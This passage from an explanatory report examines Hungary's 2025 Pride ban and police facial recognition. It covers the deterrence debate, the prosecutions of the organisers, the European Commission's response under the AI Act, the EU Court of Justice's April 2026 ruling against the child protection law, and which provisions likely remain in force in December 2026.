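Péter Heindl, a local activist, offered marchers a possible defence against fines. He registered a demonstration about the damage that wild animals cause to traffic, to be held at the same time as Pride. The police tried to prohibit it, but the Curia overruled them. Heindl argued that anyone fined for attending Pride could claim to have been at his demonstration instead. A photograph of a face in the street would not show which event the person had attended.

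### Whether the law kept people away

Critics saw the law's purpose as deterrence. A text in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025) describes facial recognition as a way to increase fear among dissenters and urges people to defeat it by marching in the largest possible numbers. Orbán had been open about wanting to stop the event. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *It Couldn’t Happen in the EU, Until It Did* (2025) quotes him advising the organisers in February not to bother preparing because it would be a waste of time and money.

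The law failed to keep people off the streets. Many people attended for the first time, partly because of the ban. HVG's *Itt vannak a legjobb képek* (2026) judges that opposition to the government motivated much of the 2025 crowd more than support for the LGBTQ community did. The next march, which the police allowed under a new government, drew at least 50,000 people, according to its organisers. That figure is consistent with the view that a large part of the 2025 crowd had come to protest against Orbán, although extreme heat may have reduced attendance.

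Turnout can rise, though, even when fear keeps some people at home. If 10,000 of the 35,000 people who marched in 2024 had been too worried to return, and 75,000 newcomers had joined the other 25,000, the total would have been 100,000. The law would have seemed to fail even though it had deterred more than a quarter of the previous year's marchers. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the attendance estimates.

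The risk also varied among the newcomers. Participants came from about 30 countries and included some 70 members of the European Parliament. Most foreign visitors would not have been in the Hungarian face register. The threat was more serious for Hungarians who had not told their family or employer that they were gay, because a letter about a fine could reveal it. Many Hungarians also could not afford the maximum fine, according to Index on Censorship.

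A large crowd can also reassure people who would otherwise be afraid. In the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's guide for participants, *Pécs Pride 2025* (2025), lawyers advised that the risk to each person falls as more people attend. Someone who followed that reasoning in Budapest might have feared facial recognition but marched anyway, because the police could hardly fine 100,000 people, yet might stay away from a protest of 200.

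Measuring deterrence would require asking people who stayed at home why they did so, and comparing groups with more and less to lose. A poll by the Hungarian institute IDEA in early July 2025 found that 50% of respondents supported the march and 33% opposed it, but people who approve of a march may still be unwilling to be filmed at it. The masks some marchers wore in Pécs are weak evidence that they worried about being recognised, since they may have worn them for other reasons.

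### The prosecutions of organisers

The authorities took no action against the marchers but prosecuted the two best-known organisers. Neither case depended on facial recognition, because both men had organised their marches openly under their own names.

Police questioned Karácsony as a suspect on 1 August 2025, while about 200 supporters gathered outside. He answered no questions and repeated that nobody could ban a municipal event. In December the police recommended charges, and in January 2026 prosecutors indicted him and proposed a fine. Karácsony refused the fine and said he would fight the case in court.

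In Pécs, police questioned the main organiser, Géza Buzás-Hábel, in October 2025. Buzás-Hábel, a teacher, faced up to a year in prison. In December he had no regrets, according to PinkNews' *Teacher facing jail for throwing Pride march regrets nothing* (2025). Prosecutors indicted him in February 2026.

The courts suspended both cases in March and referred questions to Hungary's Constitutional Court. The judge in Karácsony's case asked whether the assembly and child protection rules were compatible with the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. Prosecutors dropped the charges against both men in early June, a month after the new government took office (Lavers, 2026, *Charges against Budapest mayor for organizing Pride march dropped*). They cited the EU Court of Justice's April ruling against the child protection law. Karácsony's case therefore ended without a verdict on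 whether a city can exempt a march from the Assembly Act by holding it as its own event.

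## The Commission's response, the EU Court's ruling and what remains of the law

The European Commission criticised the Pride ban but does not appear to have opened a case against Hungary under the AI Act. The ban lost its legal basis when the EU Court of Justice ruled in April 2026 against the child protection law it rested on. In October Hungary's new parliament voted to remove that law's rules on homosexuality and gender. The Court case did not concern facial recognition, and the police power to use the technology for any infraction is probably still in force in December 2026.

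### Who can enforce the ban against a police force

The AI Act leaves enforcement of Article 5 mainly to member states. Each must name a market surveillance authority, which can investigate banned uses of AI and order them to stop. Where police use high-risk biometric systems, Article 74(8) requires the authority to be a data protection regulator or a body with the same guarantees of independence. In autumn 2025 Hungary gave the general role to its economy minister. A minister seems unlikely to meet that requirement, or to want to investigate the same government's police.

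Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up these authorities, and the Act's rules on penalties started to apply on the same day. Budapest Pride took place five weeks earlier. The ban on real-time identification already applied to the march, but the Act did not yet provide a penalty for breaking it.

It is still uncertain whether the police could be fined. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For public bodies, Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far fines apply, so a government can largely exempt its own police.

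The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models and, as Zsiros notes, supports the national authorities. It cannot inspect a police face-matching system or order a search to stop. When EDRi and its partners asked it to get technical details from Hungary, it could pass on the questions but not compel the police to answer.

That leaves the infringement procedure, which the Commission brings against the state as a whole. The Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion with a deadline, and can then refer the case to the EU Court of Justice. If the state ignores a judgment, the Commission can ask the Court for financial penalties. The Commission decides whether to start the procedure, and neither MEPs nor citizens can force it to. Marchers can rely on Article 5 in Hungarian courts, but first they would have to find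 out that the police had searched for their faces.

### What the Commission said and did

The Commission's public response ran from March to June 2025:

- In the week of the vote, spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the news site Euractiv that the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law. According to heise online's *Pride parades*, Regnier said that a breach of the AI Act depended on whether the police used facial recognition live or only afterwards. Data protection rules applied in both cases.
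- The following week a spokesperson gave Zsiros the same answer. The spokesperson added that later searches are a high-risk use requiring transparency, accountability and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, but those duties did not yet apply.
- In May, Biometric Update reported that the Commission would examine Hungary's plans under the AI Act. Seventeen member states had just asked it to use its full powers if Hungary did not change course.
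- On 25 June, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called on the Hungarian authorities to let the march go ahead without penalties for organisers or participants.
- On 27 June, the eve of the march, equality commissioner Hadja Lahbib visited Budapest and appeared in public with Karácsony.

Regnier's March statement was conditional, and the police had not yet used facial recognition at Pride, so the heise headline overstates it by calling it a reprimand for Hungary's use of the technology. János Bóka, Hungary's minister for EU affairs, rejected the criticism from the seventeen governments and said there was no Pride ban in Hungary.

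The Commission does not seem to have published the result of its examination. In October 2025, civil society groups were still asking it to open an infringement procedure, and no AI Act case against Hungary has become public since.

### The demands and the case for waiting

Benifei told Zsiros that Hungary would be the "first big test" for the AI Act and that the Commission should be very clear about it. Daniel Freund, a Green MEP, said the EU should not let Orbán abolish the right of assembly and enforce this with software reminiscent of Russia or China.

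Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act for Benifei, argued that Hungary would break the Act even if it invoked national security or presented Pride as a terrorist threat. The Act exempts AI that a state uses exclusively for national security, but that exemption is hard to apply to a register that police also search in jaywalking cases. The terrorism exception requires a genuine threat, so merely calling Pride a threat would not be enough.

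Nearly 50 human rights and digital rights groups asked the Commission to act before the Budapest march. AlgorithmWatch (2025) and other organisations started a petition for a full EU ban on face recognition in public spaces, which would go well beyond Article 5. Before the march in Pécs, Amnesty International's *Banning the Rainbow* urged the Commission to act immediately on the ban there.

The most specific demands came in a letter that ECNL, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Liberties, a European network of civil liberties groups, announced on 30 September in ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025). They asked for two things, according to EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025):

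- an infringement procedure for violations of the AI Act and the Charter of Fundamental Rights;
- an expedited procedure and, if the case went ahead, a request to the Court for interim measures that would stop Hungary using the laws until judgment.

The letter came four days before the Pécs march, too late for any court to protect the people there. It also repeated the groups' weakest claim, that the statute alone breaches Article 5. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* quotes the groups as writing that the amendments introduce facial recognition "which constitutes real-time remote biometric identification".

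The Commission said that legality depended on how the police used the system. This fits Article 5(1)(h), which bans a particular use of such systems. In spring 2025 the march had not yet taken place, so there was no use at Pride to examine. The Commission's position became harder to defend after the march, because the Hungarian authorities held nearly all the evidence of any search and may have had to delete most of it within 30 days. To find out whether the police had run live searches, the Commission had to ask quickly, and nothing public shows that it did.

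The Commission's position also covered only the AI Act. Regnier himself said that data protection rules applied whether the police searched live or afterwards, so the Commission could have opened a procedure under the Law Enforcement Directive and the Charter without knowing how fast any search had been.

The Commission had a better argument for holding back, but does not seem to have made it in public. It already had a case pending against the child protection law, and a win there would undermine the Pride ban. A second case might have ended too late to help. The first took four years and nine months from formal notice to judgment, and at that pace a procedure opened in March 2025 would have ended in December 2029. To avoid such a delay, the groups asked for interim measures, which the Court can order while a case is pending.

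The Commission's president publicly asked Hungary to allow the Pride march, but the Commission never said publicly whether it thought Hungary's facial recognition rules were legal. Karolina Iwańska of ECNL said that the EU's silence signalled to governments that they could ignore essential safeguards, which is a fair criticism of the Commission's response on facial recognition.

### The judgment of 21 April 2026

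*Commission v Hungary* (C-769/22) did reach the Court. The Commission sent Hungary formal notice in July 2021, a month after parliament passed the child protection law, and decided a year later to go to court. Sixteen member states and the European Parliament joined on the Commission's side, and none joined on Hungary's.

Hungary argued that the Commission had misread the law's intent and that the law did not discriminate. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court before it ruled, disagreed in June 2025. She found that the law rested on the prejudice that LGBTI lives are not of equal value, and that it harmed minors rather than protecting them. She reasoned that young LGBTI people who never see lives like their own cannot learn that their lives are not abnormal.

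The Court ruled against Hungary on 21 April 2026, sitting with all 27 judges, as it does only for matters of exceptional importance. It found that the law discriminated on grounds of sex and sexual orientation and violated human dignity, which Article 1 of the Charter protects. It also found a breach of Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the EU's founding values. The Court had never applied either article in this way, and the governments supporting the Commission had disagreed about whether Article 2 could be a ground on its own.

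The Court did not rule on the March 2025 amendments, the face register or the AI Act. The Commission had brought the case more than two years before parliament passed the amendments, and in an infringement case the Court judges the situation as it stood at the deadline in the Commission's reasoned opinion.

The judgment still affected the Pride ban, because section 13/A of the Assembly Act takes its content from section 6/A of the Child Protection Act. National authorities must set aside national rules that conflict with EU law, so from 21 April the police could no longer lawfully prohibit a march for showing homosexuality or gender change.

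*Vége a Budapest Pride-ügynek, ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergellyel szemben* (Benics, 2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges against Karácsony, saying that organising the march was no longer a crime because the provision behind the ban conflicts with EU law. The judgment did not delete any Hungarian provision, though, so a later government could still find section 13/A in the statute book.

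### The permitted march and the request for repeal

Péter Magyar's government took office in May 2026. On 27 May the organisers of that year's Budapest Pride notified the police of the event, and on 29 May the police announced that it could go ahead, according to PinkNews' *Budapest mayor cleared as prosecutors drop Pride case after EU court ruling* (2026). Tamás Terdik, then Budapest's police chief, told the city assembly that the police had found no reason to prohibit it. The legislation was the same as in 2025, as Vatai (2026) points out in *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”*.

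Only weeks earlier, on 11 March, the police had banned a silent, stationary demonstration for the International Transgender Day of Visibility, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). Szabolcs Hegyi, a legal expert at TASZ, told Czene that he suspected Orbán had ordered the 2025 ban and that the change of government explained the new decision. This is plausible, but the Court's judgment alone would have obliged the police to accept the march. The judgment and the change of government both came between the two decisions, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

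Prime Minister Magyar offered another explanation in RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), saying that the 2025 march could have taken place under the existing rules because the police could have decided not to prohibit it. The Curia's rulings make this doubtful. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyulekezesi joggal kapcsolatos jogszabaly modositasi javaslatok* (2026) concludes from them that any appearance of homosexuality or transgender identity at an assembly is enough to make it unlawful. It cites the Pécs march, which the Curia let the police ban even though the march also commemorated victims of the Holocaust.

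Magyar also said that the government was ready to amend the law if professional or civil society groups thought it necessary. On 18 June six organisations told the government and the relevant parliamentary committees that it was. Their proposal, reported in HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026), had three main parts:

- repeal section 13/A of the Assembly Act, so that it can never again serve as grounds for harassing citizens;
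- repeal the infraction rules that allow fines for attending a banned Pride;
- return the Facial Image Analysis Act to its earlier wording, and then consult the public on how serious an offence must be to justify facial recognition.

In their last request, the groups asked for the old limit on facial recognition by police to be restored while the country discussed where to set a new one. They did not ask for a complete ban.

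The march took place on 27 June with all these provisions still in force. It ran from the Opera across Elisabeth Bridge to the Vérmező park. Pride spokesperson Zita Hrubi had expected fewer people than in 2025 but more than in 2024, and the organisers' later count was consistent with this. Kárpáti's *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok* relayed a warning from the Brussels news site EUobserver that the rules allowing biometric surveillance and penalties for attendance had survived the change of government.

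### The child protection law of October 2026

The government submitted its own reform on 14 September. Euronews' *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection law after EU court ruling* (2026) reports that the changes could end discrimination against sexual minorities and help release more EU funding for Hungary.

Most of the bill dealt with other matters. It tightened age ratings for broadcasters, restricted political and commercial advertising in public places that could harm children, and sped up decisions about children who stay in hospital only because they have nowhere else to go. It also banned giving children access to pornography, gratuitous depictions of sexuality, and content that promotes sexual violence or exploitation.

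Ancsy (2026), in *Benyújtotta a kormány a gyermekek jogainak és biztonságának megerősítését célzó törvényjavaslatot*, lists the six acts that the bill would amend, which cover child protection, advertising, criminal records, the media, public education and election procedure. The list does not include the Assembly Act, the Infraction Act or the Facial Image Analysis Act.

Parliament passed the bill on 13 October, with Fidesz, KDNP and Our Homeland voting against. The bill removes the anti-LGBTQ provisions of the 2021 law, according to Lavers's *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from ‘child protection’ law* (2026). Brussels welcomed their removal, Euronews' *Elfogadta a parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026) reports.

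### What is in force in December 2026

MPs could have added the three missing acts to the bill before the vote, or changed them separately since. There is no clear public sign that they did either, so the March 2025 amendments are probably still in force. The table shows the likely status of each part.

| Provision | Likely position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rules on homosexuality and gender in section 6/A of the Child Protection Act | Contrary to EU law since the April judgment; parliament voted in October to remove them |
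| Ban on assemblies in section 13/A of the Assembly Act | Still in the text, but without the content that police used against Pride |
| Infraction of attending a banned assembly | Still in force |
| Facial recognition for every infraction | Still in force |
| Constitutional priority of child protection over freedom of assembly | Still in force, since an ordinary act cannot change it |

Facial recognition can outlast the Pride ban because the two provisions apply under different conditions. The ban, in section 13/A, applies only if an assembly shows something that section 6/A prohibits. Once section 6/A no longer mentions homosexuality or gender change, a march cannot violate it on that ground. The face-matching clause in section 56(5) of the Infraction Act requires only an infraction and an unknown perpetrator. It does not refer to Pride, children or the Child Protection Act.

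If a few hundred people blocked a Budapest bridge in a 2027 protest over pensions and some of them stepped off the pavement, the police could take a still from a video and search the national register for a protester's face, as they could in 2025.

A government hostile to Pride could also use section 13/A again. According to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026), the old section 6/A also covered content that "depicts sexuality for its own sake", and the October bill kept a similar rule. A future police chief could present the 2025 pictures of men kissing and of drag queens as gratuitous sexual content, although the organisers could cite the EU judgment in response. If the ban succeeded, the authorities could again fine people who attended and use facial recognition to identify them.

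Parliament could easily restore the old limit by allowing face searches only for infractions punishable by confinement. With 98% of the vote counted, Magyar's Tisza party had 138 of the 199 seats, more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. But Hungary is under little outside pressure to restore the limit. The Court's judgment obliged it to change the child protection law, and the reported link to EU funding concerned the same law, so neither requires Hungary to narrow its use of the face register.

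A case at the European Court of Human Rights may not change that either. Buzás-Hábel and four organisations brought it in January 2026 over the treatment of Pécs Pride. ILGA-Europe describes it as a complaint about peaceful assembly and discrimination, and does not mention facial recognition.
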